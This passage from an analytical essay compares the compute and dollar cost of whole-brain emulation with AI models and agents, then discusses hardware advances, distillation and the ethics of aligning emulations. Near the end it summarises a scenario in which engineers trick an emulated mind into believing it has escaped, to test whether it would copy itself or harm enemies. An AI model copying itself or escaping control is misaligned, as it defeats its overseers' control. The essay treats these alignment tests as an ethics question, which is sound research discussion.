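The second comparison counts chips rather than money, so the 2026 rise in rents doesn't affect it. The essay assumes that one running copy, or instance, of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could then run 1,250 to 2,500 instances. If each instance of a leading model in 2028–2030 needs 100 chips, the number drops to 200.

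The idea of an instance does need updating, because each one serves many users at once. A chip that has fetched the model's weights from memory can apply them to hundreds of conversations in the same step. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, provides a way to estimate how many. It calculates that running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) written, if the chips are always busy. At $2.95 an hour, an H100 would have to produce about 2,300 to 6,800 tokens a second to reach those prices. If each conversation receives 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, one chip serves roughly 50 to 140 conversations, and 20,000 chips serve one to three million.

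So the same cluster could instead run a couple of thousand AI workers if each worker is a copy of the model, or a couple of million if each is a conversation with it. The larger number is for cheap open models writing short answers under ideal conditions. Frontier models are probably bigger, and long tasks fill memory with text that the model has to keep consulting, so fewer conversations fit on a chip.

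Anyone with a fixed stock of chips should use this comparison, because it shows what they give up to run an emulation.

### Against the price of finished work

The largest ratio in the essay is for writing a 2,000-word memo. An AI model would use about 3,000 tokens, which cost between 3 and 9 cents at the essay's price for leading models of $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated analyst who spent four hours on the memo would cost $160,000, or two to five million times as much. At five times real time, the ratio is closer to one million, the essay's round figure.

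Token prices have fallen since then. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which analyses traffic through a service that passes customers' requests to models from dozens of developers, reports that the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, so that figure overstates how much the best models' prices dropped. If the best models' prices hadn't changed, the higher chip rent alone would put the ratio at three to eight million. If they had fallen as fast as the average, the memo would cost about a cent, and the ratio would be 16 to 50 million.

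A memo written in one pass is a poor stand-in for four hours of an analyst's work, though. The analyst would look things up, test an argument, throw out a draft and start again. AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use software tools along the way, do something more comparable, and they use far more tokens. In OpenRouter's October data, customers' agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request. If each turn is one request, a conversation uses

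112 × 86,200 ≈ 9.7 million tokens,

over 3,000 times as many as the memo. The cost rises much less, because about 99% of these tokens are text the model reads, mostly its own earlier work sent back to it at each step. Providers keep the processed form of repeated text in a cache and charge little for reusing it. On average, a written token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. Agents therefore paid only about $0.12 per million tokens in November, which makes the whole conversation cost about $1.20.

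Better models cost more. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only about a quarter of tokens. That implies an average price of about $0.50 per million tokens, or about $5 for the conversation. Four hours of emulation at the November rent cost $236,000. If the agent's work is as good as the analyst's, the emulation costs between 50,000 and 200,000 times as much. A job that needed the most expensive models, or ten attempts, might cost $50, which would lower the ratio to about 5,000.

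| An emulation compared with | Ratio in the essay | Ratio with late-2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| A professional at $200 an hour | 40–200 | 60–300 |
| AI instances on the same chips | 1,250–2,500 | 1,250–2,500 |
| AI conversations on the same chips | Not estimated | 1–3 million |
| A memo written in one pass | About 1 million | 3–50 million |
| A long agent task replacing four hours' work | Not estimated | 50,000–200,000 |

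All the late-2026 figures assume 20,000 chips. With 50,000, every ratio is two and a half times larger.

The finished-work comparison matters to anyone who hopes emulations could cover their costs by selling their work. It is also the closest to the definition of the compute penalty, but is measured in dollars instead of computing.

### Why the answers are so far apart

Most of the spread comes from the choice of unit of work. The unit could be an hour of attention, a running copy of a model or a finished memo, which an AI model can write in under a minute. Shiller (2026) faced a similar problem in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which tries to count future AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. One model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, so the number of individuals depends on how you define an individual. Counting computation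 instead avoids that problem, but it requires a judgment about how much computation corresponds to how much mind.

Prices add a second distortion, because the emulation's price here is the rent on its chips, while the AI's price is whatever its seller charges. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, a rise in rent from $2 to $2.95 and an 84% fall in token prices make an emulation look nine times more expensive relative to the AI, even if the emulation's code is unchanged. Phillips argues that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge. To the extent that this is true, the price ratio overstates the difference in computing.

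However, subsidy can't explain much of a ratio of 100,000. Ornn's figures are costs to someone paying full rent for the chips, and they are far below the $10 to $30 that the essay assumed for leading models. Ornn also finds that completing a task with the cheapest suitable open model costs about a fifth as much as with a comparably intelligent closed model. Closed models' prices evidently include a good deal besides the cost of running them.

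Quality can shrink the ratio more than either. If a professional has to spend an hour checking the agent's memo before anyone can rely on it, the AI route costs about $200 instead of $1 or $5, and almost all of that pays for the professional's time. The emulation then costs roughly 1,200 times as much as the AI route, instead of 50,000 times or more. For work that AI can't yet do to the required standard at any price, the only useful number in the table is the emulation's premium over a human professional. As AI improves, it can do more of this work with a professional checking the result.

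### How much of the penalty comes from copying biology

An emulation could need a lot of computing because copying cells is a wasteful way to get a brain's abilities, or because those abilities take a lot of computing compared with what AI models do. Estimating the computing needed to match the brain's abilities without copying its cells can separate these explanations. Carlsmith (2020) made such an estimate for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusted most estimates how much detail a model of the brain's mechanisms needs to perform the same tasks. Other methods scaled up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or visual cortex, or used the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is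 more likely than not enough, given the right software, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

That is also roughly the speed of an H100's tensor cores. By Carlsmith's central estimate, then, a program that did everything a brain does, efficiently and in a form that suits the chip, might need the arithmetic of a single H100. Four hours of it would cost $11.80. The penalty for the four-hour task now splits in two:

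copying biology: 20,000 chips ÷ 1 chip = 20,000

brain-scale function against present AI: $11.80 ÷ ($1.20 to $5) ≈ 2.4 to 10

Multiplied together, these give back the 50,000 to 200,000 in the table. On this reckoning nearly all of the penalty comes from biological detail.

The factor of 20,000 is the product of two smaller factors. Even with event-driven updating, the essay's central case requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 1,200 times Carlsmith's figure. The other factor, about 17, comes from the poor fit between brain simulation and AI chips.

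The smaller factor covers the other differences between a whole human mind and an AI agent at work. Much of the brain controls movement, processes vision or keeps the body alive, and contributes little to writing a memo. An AI company also spreads the cost of holding a model in memory over many customers, which is harder to do with an emulation that has its own private memories.

The split is much less certain than the total, because Carlsmith's range moves the boundary a hundredfold in either direction. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, brain-scale function would need 100 H100s, so biology would account for a factor of 200 and the rest for a factor of 240 to 1,000. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, present AI agents would already use more computing than a brain's abilities require.

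Memory could shift it just as far. Carlsmith deliberately assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, and warned that real computers would have to supply them. If the efficient program had to store even one byte for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, it would fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s. Copying biology would then explain a factor of only about 10, and most of the penalty would come from the size of a human mind compared with an AI model. Nobody knows whether a mind can do without that much storage. This matters because engineers can hope to remove biological waste from an emulation and still have the same person, but removing human function would leave something less than a person.

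Matching a brain's performance might take less than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, since there may be more efficient ways to do it that resemble neither brains nor current AI. It could also take more, though Carlsmith put the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. If it does take that much, the 20,000-chip emulation would be too crude to think like a person, so its price would be irrelevant.

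### When only one person will do

Supporters of emulation can object that nobody would buy an emulation to write memos, and that the first customers would want a particular person for their judgement, values or memories, or because others trust them. The sceptical essay largely agrees, and says that any case for emulations has to rest on something that specifically requires a human.

Given this objection, the compute penalty relative to AI doesn't measure value for money where no machine can replace the person. The $200 professional may not be a good substitute either. A living expert can work only a limited number of hours, and present scanning methods require the person to have died, so the original is no longer available for hire. A buyer who wants 50 copies of the same trusted adviser has no market wage to compare with the cost of emulation.

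The price per hour does not change. A hundred hours of consultation with one emulation would still cost $5.9 million at the November rent, and its 20,000 chips would still be unavailable for anything else. But a buyer could buy fewer hours by having an AI agent do the research and drafting for a few dollars, leaving the emulated person to spend ten minutes on the decision. Those ten minutes would cost about $9,800, compared with $236,000 for having the emulation do the whole job.

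But a living expert can use AI in the same way, and ten minutes of a $200-an-hour professional's time cost $33. Delegation makes both cheaper, but the emulation still costs about 300 times as much. Running it is worthwhile only if ten minutes of the emulated person's judgement are worth nearly $10,000 more than ten minutes of anyone else's available.

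## Which engineering advances would narrow the gap?

The gap would narrow only if the cost of emulation fell by a larger factor than the cost of machine learning. Cheaper chips alone would not achieve this, because they lower both costs by the same factor. Savings specific to machine learning would widen the gap.

### The ratio as a race between growth rates

Suppose that each year better hardware divides both costs by a factor H. Savings specific to emulation divide its cost by a further factor E, and savings specific to machine learning divide the cost of a given piece of AI work by a further factor M. Then

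next year's penalty = this year's penalty × (H × M) ÷ (H × E) = this year's penalty × M ÷ E.

H cancels, and after t years the penalty has grown by a factor of (M ÷ E)ᵗ.

The research group Epoch AI finds that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, so H is about 1.5. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that came from better chips and some from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a threefold saving each year from better algorithms, so M is about 3.

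If emulation has no savings of its own, E is 1 and the penalty triples every year. A penalty of 100,000, which is within the range for a long agent task in late 2026, becomes 900,000 after two years and 24 million after five. Emulation engineers could hold it steady only by cutting the computation they need to a third every year, using methods that don't help AI companies. A single thousandfold reduction would offset a little over six years of machine learning progress.

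M varies with the kind of work, however. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on graduate-level science questions, the price of matching the best group's performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of matching the worst group's fell only 1.7-fold, barely above the trend in hardware. The penalty therefore grows fastest for work that AI has only just learned to do, and may grow slowly for work that cheap models learned to do long ago. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI also expects the fall in prices to slow eventually, because very small models probably can't have strong general abilities however developers train them. It adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models that imitate larger ones.

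The penalty also starts much lower for new kinds of work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models get bigger and reason at greater length. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which a difficult job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If an emulated person needed four hours for the same job, at a cost of $236,000, the penalty would start at about 5 and reach about 470 in two years. Emulation would come closest to competing for only a short time after AI first became able to do the job.

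The equation assumes that better hardware helps emulation and AI equally, but over the long run it has helped AI more. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip, from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price after inflation, or 37 times as much performance per dollar. But memory grew only 18-fold, from 16 GB to 288 GB, so memory per dollar improved 3.3-fold in nine years, or about 14% a year. An emulation needs chips mainly to store its synapses, so hardware progress over those years would have made the penalty about 11 times larger. Much of AI's advantage came from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked and which brain simulations can't use.

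The two trends have been closer lately. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and its figures imply about $42,000 for a GB300. Between those two chips, memory per dollar rose 2.2-fold and AI performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold. AI also gained by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, which are too coarse for most of an emulation's calculations. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits, so machine learning has nearly exhausted one of the gains that emulation mostly cannot share.

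### More memory on each chip

A human emulation that can learn and keeps all its synapses needs about 3.5 PB of memory, or 4.5 PB if it stores its learning variables more precisely. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory for its Rubin chip, AMD lists 432 GB for its MI455X, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reports 1 TB for a successor to Rubin due in 2027.

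| Chip | Fast memory | Chips to hold 3.5 PB | Chips to hold 4.5 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 44,000 | 56,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 25,000 | 32,000 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| MI455X | 432 GB | 8,100 | 10,400 |
| Rubin Ultra | 1 TB | 3,500 | 4,500 |

The chip counts in the last rows are probably too low, because arithmetic becomes the limit. From the H100 to Rubin, memory grew 3.6-fold, but the speed of the ordinary 32-bit circuits only doubled, to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The central estimate for an event-driven emulation with learning is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would take 9,200 Rubin chips, three-quarters of the number needed for memory. For 3,500 Rubin Ultras to be enough, each would need 2.6 times Rubin's speed on ordinary arithmetic. Using 16-bit numbers would ease this if the newer chips' ordinary circuits handle them twice as fast, as the H100's do.

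Using fewer chips may not lower the cost. The purchase price per gigabyte of memory halved between the H100's generation and the B300's, but the rental price per gigabyte was still about the same in late 2026.

Memory also makes up a growing share of AI chips' component costs. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and only three companies make most of it. In June 2026, TrendForce predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* that contract prices for HBM would rise in 2027 to several times their current level. That increase would affect an emulation more than almost any other program.

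Cheaper memory would also benefit AI, since AI models need memory for their weights and for the text of long tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Larger memories would make emulation easier to build but would do little to narrow the gap with AI.

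### Could slower memory hold the quiet synapses?

Computers also contain ordinary memory chips, which are slower than HBM and usually cheaper. A minority of neurons in the cortex produce most of the spikes, so an event-driven simulation would seldom need the synapse records of the rest. A program could keep the busy neurons' outgoing synapses in HBM and those of quiet neurons in ordinary memory. When a quiet neuron fires, the program could start fetching its synapse records during the delay before the spike reaches its targets.

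Current machines already have both kinds of memory. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20.7 TB of HBM and room for up to 54 TB of slower memory attached to its general-purpose processors. Holding 3.5 PB takes 169 racks with HBM alone but 47 with both. However, the arithmetic for one emulation takes 128 racks at 32-bit precision, so using both reduces the number of racks by a factor of 1.3 rather than 3.6. If 16-bit numbers double the speed, 64 racks might be enough, a reduction by a factor of 2.6.

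This works only if the quiet neurons produce a small enough share of the updates. With 128 racks, the fast memory would hold about three-quarters of the synapses, and the slow memory would hold those of the quietest quarter of neurons. The links to the slow memory carry at most 8.3 PB a second in total, and scattered reads might achieve 10–30% of that. The whole emulation moves about 11 PB a second when its neurons average one spike per second, so the slow memory could handle roughly 8–23% of the updates. It seems plausible that the quietest quarter of neurons would produce no more than that. With 64 racks, the quietest 60% or so would have to produce at most 4–11% of the updates, which is a much stricter condition. Nobody has measured firing rates across a whole human brain, and a neuron that is quiet all week may fire heavily when the person remembers something or takes up a different task.

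The price advantage of slow memory has also shrunk. TrendForce (2025) reported that the then-current kind of HBM had cost four to five times as much as ordinary server memory, and expected that ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. Ordinary memory became more expensive because demand for AI servers created a shortage of it. S&P Global (2026) collected forecasts that the price of ordinary memory would rise by 54% to 116% during 2026, depending on the manufacturer.

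Still, ordinary memory is a tiny part of the cost of the machine described so far. At the manufacturers' forecast 2026 prices of $0.70 to $1.06 per gigabit, 3.5 PB would cost $20–30 million. The 44,000 H100s needed to hold the same data would cost $1.1 billion. Most of the difference pays for tensor cores an emulation can't use and for memory speed it needs only for its busy synapses. A machine designed for emulation could combine a lot of cheap memory with simple processors. AI companies would gain much less from it because their programs depend on dense arithmetic.

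Ordinary memory alone would be too slow, though. A typical 64 GB server module delivers about 45 GB a second, so the 55,000 modules needed would supply at most 2.5 PB a second. That is less than a quarter of what the updates require, even before losses from scattered access. The designers would have to add fast memory for the busy synapses or spread the data over many more, smaller modules, and either would raise the cost well above $30 million.

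### Neuromorphic and wafer-scale hardware

Neuromorphic chips seem well suited to emulation because they run spiking neurons directly, keep memory and processing close together, and do little work when no spikes arrive. The main obstacle is again the amount of memory.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is the largest system built from its Loihi 2 chips. By Intel's figures, its 1,152 chips support 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it can run all those neurons up to 20 times faster than real time. Matching the human brain would take 75 Hala Points for the neurons and about 1,300 for the synapses. But each Loihi 2 chip has only about 25 MB of memory for up to 120 million synapses, which is less than two bits per synapse, and the learning synapse assumed here needs about 160 bits. Hala Point has about 29 GB of memory on its chips in total, roughly a third as much as one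 H100, so storing the brain's synapses at 160 bits each would take around 120,000 Hala Points.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, avoids this limit by attaching 2 GB of ordinary memory to each chip. Each chip has 152 small processors, of a kind common in phones, programmed to simulate neurons and synapses. Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a full machine of about 35,000 chips in *SpiNNaker2*, designed to run in real time. It would have some 70 TB of memory, enough for 3.5 trillion learning synapses, so about 50 of these machines could store a human brain's synapses. SpiNNaker2 is the closest hardware built so far to the cheap-memory machine described above, but nobody has shown that it can update detailed, learning synapses fast enough at that scale.

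BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, represents neurons with analogue circuits whose voltages physically follow the neurons' equations, and it runs 1,000 times faster than real time. Each chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, *The BrainScaleS-2 accelerated neuromorphic system with hybrid plasticity*, 2022), so a human brain would need 1.3 billion chips. A digital processor can simulate many neurons in turn, so it can handle a larger network by running more slowly. This is very difficult with analogue circuits because each one represents only one neuron at a time.

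Wafer-scale chips are made from a whole silicon wafer instead of a piece cut from one. The best known, Cerebras's WSE-3, was designed for AI. It has 44 GB of memory and can move 21 PB a second between that memory and its processors. That is about twice the bandwidth that event-driven updates need for an entire human brain, but storing the brain would take 80,000 wafers.

| Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Learning synapses it could store | Units for a human brain |
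|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | Up to 20 times | 1.4 billion | 120,000 |
| SpiNNaker2, full machine | 1 | 3.5 trillion | 50 |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 1,000 times | 131,000, of a simpler kind | 1.3 billion |
| Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | Not shown at this scale | 2.1 billion | 80,000 |

Neuromorphic chips have a clearer advantage in energy. *Loihi* (Davies, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2018) reported about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation on the first Loihi chip. Hala Point's maximum power and peak rate imply about 7 picojoules. An emulation on 50,000 H100s, each drawing 700 watts, would use about 200,000 picojoules per synaptic update, though that figure covers everything the chips do, including the neurons' arithmetic.

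These peak figures come from very simple synapses under favourable conditions. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2020) reports a more realistic test on the first generation of SpiNNaker, using a model of a square millimetre of cortex with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. This was the first real-time run of the model, but it used about 600,000 picojoules per synaptic event, comparable with the GPUs of the day. Conventional processors have since run the same model faster than real time.

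Energy hardly affects the price of computing. An H100 rents for $2.95 an hour and uses 7 cents of electricity in that time, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A neuromorphic machine could cut the electricity bill a thousandfold and still cost more if it needed more silicon to store the same synapses.

### How much biological detail can go?

Modeling each neuron as a single point instead of five compartments would cut the arithmetic for the neurons themselves by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It would hardly reduce the memory needed, because a neuron's variables take up little space compared with the records of its roughly 2,000 synapses. Memory determines how many H100s an emulation needs, so simpler neurons would save almost no chips. They would become useful if another advance made memory plentiful and left arithmetic as the limit.

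Storing fewer variables per synapse would save memory. Each synapse's record holds its target, its strength, and the variables behind brief and lasting changes in strength. However, the easiest variables to drop are the ones that let an emulated person learn. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues used less than a quarter of the memory per synapse assumed here, but it could not learn.

Experiments on flies suggest that very simple neuron models can be enough for some purposes. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the whole brain of an adult fruit fly as more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire points. They took the wiring from a complete map of a fly's brain, gave every neuron the same electrical properties, and left out neuromodulators, learning and the neurons' shapes. When they activated the model's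 taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that drive feeding. It also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming the antennae.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used even simpler units, without spikes, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They fixed the wiring according to the map and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies that they had not used in training. Accurate wiring evidently compensates for much missing cellular detail, at least in a well-studied circuit whose function is known.

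*Systematic integration of structural and functional data into multi-scale models of mouse primary visual cortex* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2020) directly compares two versions of a 230,000-neuron model of that region. The versions had identical connections, but one used branching, multi-compartment neurons and the other used point neurons. Both reproduced the firing rates and movement-direction preferences recorded in mice about equally well. However, the researchers had adjusted connection strengths in both versions to fit recorded activity, which may have compensated for the missing branches in the point version.

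Work on single neurons suggests the opposite. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one large cortical neuron from a rat. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. One hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed a type of receptor that lets a branch of the neuron respond out of proportion to its input. A point neuron can't reproduce this disproportionate response. It is unknown whether a person's behaviour depends on it.

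None of these studies tested whether an emulation can keep one person's judgement and character through months of learning, as an emulated researcher would have to in an emulation-first strategy. They covered responses lasting seconds, averaged over many animals, in circuits for sensing and moving, and a model could reproduce all of those responses without preserving a person's judgement or character.

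Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling the question in small animals first, by recording wiring, molecules, neural activity and responses to switching chosen neurons on or off, all in the same animal. Researchers could then build the most detailed model the data allow, remove one feature at a time, and see when its predictions get worse. For the results to be relevant to emulation, they would also have to check whether a model of one animal predicts that animal better than it predicts another, and whether it still does after both have learned something new.

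Data are the main constraint on these tests. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Computing is a smaller problem, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need only 1–2 TB of memory, which one or two Rubin Ultras could supply. The tests might also show that emulations need more detail, perhaps including the glial cells and neuromodulators that current models omit. That would increase the compute penalty.

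### What the savings add up to

| Advance | Plausible saving for an emulation | Evidence | Does machine learning benefit too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI chips | About 1.5-fold a year, less for memory | Measured prices | Yes, at least as much |
| More memory per chip, H100 to Rubin generation | 3.6-fold fewer chips, but at most about 2-fold lower cost | Specifications and prices | Yes |
| Slow memory for quiet synapses | 1.3- to 2.6-fold fewer racks | Calculation only | Partly |
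| Machine built around ordinary memory | Perhaps several-fold | Component prices, no tested design | Little |
| Neuromorphic chips with all memory on the chip | None unless synapses can be very simple | Working hardware, simplified networks | Little so far |
| Point neurons | 1.3- to 20-fold less arithmetic, almost no memory | Short-term responses in flies and mice | No |
| Smaller synapse records | 2- to 4-fold less memory | Simulations that could not learn | No |

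Multiplying the factors in this table together would overstate the combined saving. Larger chips and slow memory both relieve the shortage of memory, and neither helps once arithmetic is the limit. The saving from a machine built around ordinary memory already includes the saving from slow memory. Neuromorphic chips owe much of their efficiency to updating synapses only when spikes arrive, which the estimate of 3.5 PB and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s already assumes. The savings from smaller records and from deleting weak synapses do multiply, but both remove information, and a brain that tolerates either change alone may not tolerate both.

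When these changes are combined, the largest remaining requirement determines how many chips the machine needs. The starting point is 12,000 Rubin chips. Suppose slow memory holds most of the synapses and point neurons reduce arithmetic enough that it no longer limits the machine's size. Storing the synapses still takes at least 3,400 chips, even with every slot for slow memory filled. Moving the data takes 1,900 to 5,700, depending on how well the program handles scattered records. The machine therefore shrinks to between 3,400 and 5,700 chips, a two- to fourfold saving. Halving each synapse's record would halve both requirements and bring the total saving to between four- and sevenfold. If AI algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that progress would cancel a sevenfold saving in less than two years.

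## Would a cheaper copy keep the motives it was chosen for?

Engineering that leaves the biology intact might cut the computing an emulation needs four- to sevenfold. Replacing the biology could save far more, since Carlsmith's estimate implies that a program could match the brain's abilities with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. But the reason to accept an emulation's extra computing is to get human motives, and nobody knows which parts of the brain's machinery produce them. An engineer who replaces that machinery with something that needs less computing may keep the abilities and lose the motives without noticing, because the two versions could behave alike in every test.

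A network trained to reproduce an emulation's outputs would not count as an emulation by the standards of Zanichelli and colleagues. Their minimum requirements include accurate wiring, neurons with compartments, diverse cell types, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that grow and disappear. Even the detailed scenario behind the chip estimates falls short, because it omits neuromodulators. The trained network is a simulation, and the safety argument depends on the difference between a simulation and an emulation.

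### Distilling a person

Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, and AI companies often do this with their own models. To distil an emulated person, researchers would first have to build the full emulation, the teacher. They would record its responses to many situations, then train a smaller network, the student, to respond in the same way. After testing the student in situations left out of its training, they could run it in place of the emulation. The full compute penalty would then apply only to the hours the teacher spent generating data.

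How much the student can learn depends on what researchers record. In the most favourable case, the brain divides cleanly into regions. Researchers could then record the spikes entering and leaving each region, train a replacement for each, and install the replacements one at a time, checking whether the rest of the brain still worked as before. If neurons fire once a second on average, each second of running the teacher yields 86 billion spikes to learn from, compared with two or three spoken words if researchers can use only its behaviour. Many spikes are redundant, so these figures exaggerate the difference. Even so, according to the sceptical 2026 essay behind the chip estimates, behaviour would probably supply useful information orders of magnitude more slowly, which would require far more hours of teaching.

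Replacing regions would also preserve more of the original's causal structure, because the regions would still exchange the same signals, even though each produced them in a new way. A student trained on behaviour alone is closer to the language model trained on a diary. An emulation provides much better training data than a diary, because researchers can ask it about a childhood memory, or reload it from a saved file and offer it the same choice with one detail changed. But the student still learns only from the situations researchers thought to present.

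The essay's guess is that researchers could capture the next few seconds of a person's responses at a modest cost compared with creating the emulation. It gives no estimate for capturing conduct over months. One difficulty is that long examples are expensive. At November rents, ten seconds of the teacher's time costs about $160 and a year costs $517 million. For the price of one example of how a year changes the person, researchers could buy about three million ten-second examples of how the person reacts. A student would need many such years, spent in different circumstances, to learn which experiences change the person and how.

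Errors also build up, because each state of the student depends on the one before. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for only up to about 20 seconds, even though a worm has just 300 neurons. They were given no data on what the worm was sensing, so a model with that data might stay accurate for longer. A distilled person would have to stay accurate for months, and would also need some substitute for plasticity.

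Operators could keep the teacher available and have it redo a sample of the student's work. If it redid one hour in a hundred, the checks would add about $590 to the cost of each hour of the student's work. This could work well for short, self-contained decisions. But after months on the job, the student would have memories the teacher lacked, and the teacher could not judge decisions based on them without living through the same months.

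### The moral cost of the training data

If an emulation is conscious, someone has to live through every year of training data it produces. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate what that could involve with an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her until she can think coherently, which takes her through states resembling dreams and psychosis. They trick her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or kill her enemies, and when she chooses badly they erase her memory and alter her parameters. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values don't change. For office work, they reset her to a state in which she believes she has just come back from a holiday.

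Refining Emma's values takes about 10 million subjective years, and testing groups of her copies takes another 10 billion. Bradley and Saad conclude there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, though they do not claim it is impossible to do ethically. The compute penalty rules out anything on Emma's scale for now, since 10 million years of emulation would cost about $5 quadrillion at November rents. But the same wrongs could still be done to one emulated person over a single subjective year.

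Using only volunteers who understood the project and agreed to the recordings would avoid some of these wrongs. Consent is harder to reconcile with the most informative experiments, because researchers have to deceive volunteers to record how they behave when they believe nobody is watching, and have to stage a bereavement to record how they respond to one.

Emma's story also shows how alignment work could defeat its own purpose. Before she goes on sale, her engineers spend millions of years changing her brain until her behaviour passes their tests. Her good conduct then comes from training, as it would in a machine-learning system, so her human origins provide little further assurance about her motives.

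### Routes that skip the full copy

Some researchers would like to avoid building the expensive teacher emulation. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders who compared "hi-fi" emulation, based on detailed brain maps, with a "lo-fi" alternative. Lo-fi researchers would use deep learning to fit a good-enough model to large amounts of brain activity and behaviour, without working out the underlying mechanisms. Participants roughly estimated that a human lo-fi model would take $1–2 billion and seven years, compared with $2–4 billion and ten years for hi-fi, although the lo-fi working group thought a comprehensive model might take 20 years. A lo-fi model would also be much cheaper to run, since it could use the same kinds of network, and therefore the same chips, as current AI.

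Supporters of the cheaper copy claim it would have human motives. The workshop's comparison lists a "human-like aligned AGI" among the benefits. It also lists the main reasons for doubt, which are that data is scarce and that it is hard to cover enough situations for the model to behave well in unfamiliar ones. The hi-fi working group considered its own approach safer.

Recordings of brain activity provide more evidence about motives than behaviour alone. Suppose two people both return a lost wallet, one out of sympathy and the other for fear of being caught. A model fitted to their behaviour can't distinguish them, but a model fitted to their brain activity might, if the recordings are detailed enough. Present methods can't record a whole human brain in nearly that much detail. Work on animals is further along. Catalin Mitelut, who received a grant from the Foresight Institute, models the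 behaviour of rodents, evaluates how well the models capture reward and value, and studies how adversarial attacks can mislead them.

"Scanless" emulation would produce a human brain by simulating its biological development. At the workshop, Roman Bauer presented related work that aims to grow a simulated brain from a single precursor cell. This avoids the cost of scanning and nobody has to die, but the finished brain would have as many neurons and synapses as any other, so it would take as much computing to run. Because it would not be a copy of a particular person, it would have no record of past conduct, and the only evidence of its motives would be its human biology. Somebody would also have to raise it in a simulated world.

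Supporters of the scanless approach argue that even a badly behaved human gives some weight to what other people care about, whereas reinforcement learning may pull AI systems further from the human thinking they absorbed from text. They would at first forbid the simulated people from modifying themselves, then let one volunteer become slightly cleverer while the others watched. A critic answered that beings who routinely create and delete copies of themselves would probably develop different norms about the value of life. The critic also argued that many human values come from living in a body. The proposal's defender accepted part of this and suggested storing copies so they could be revived later.

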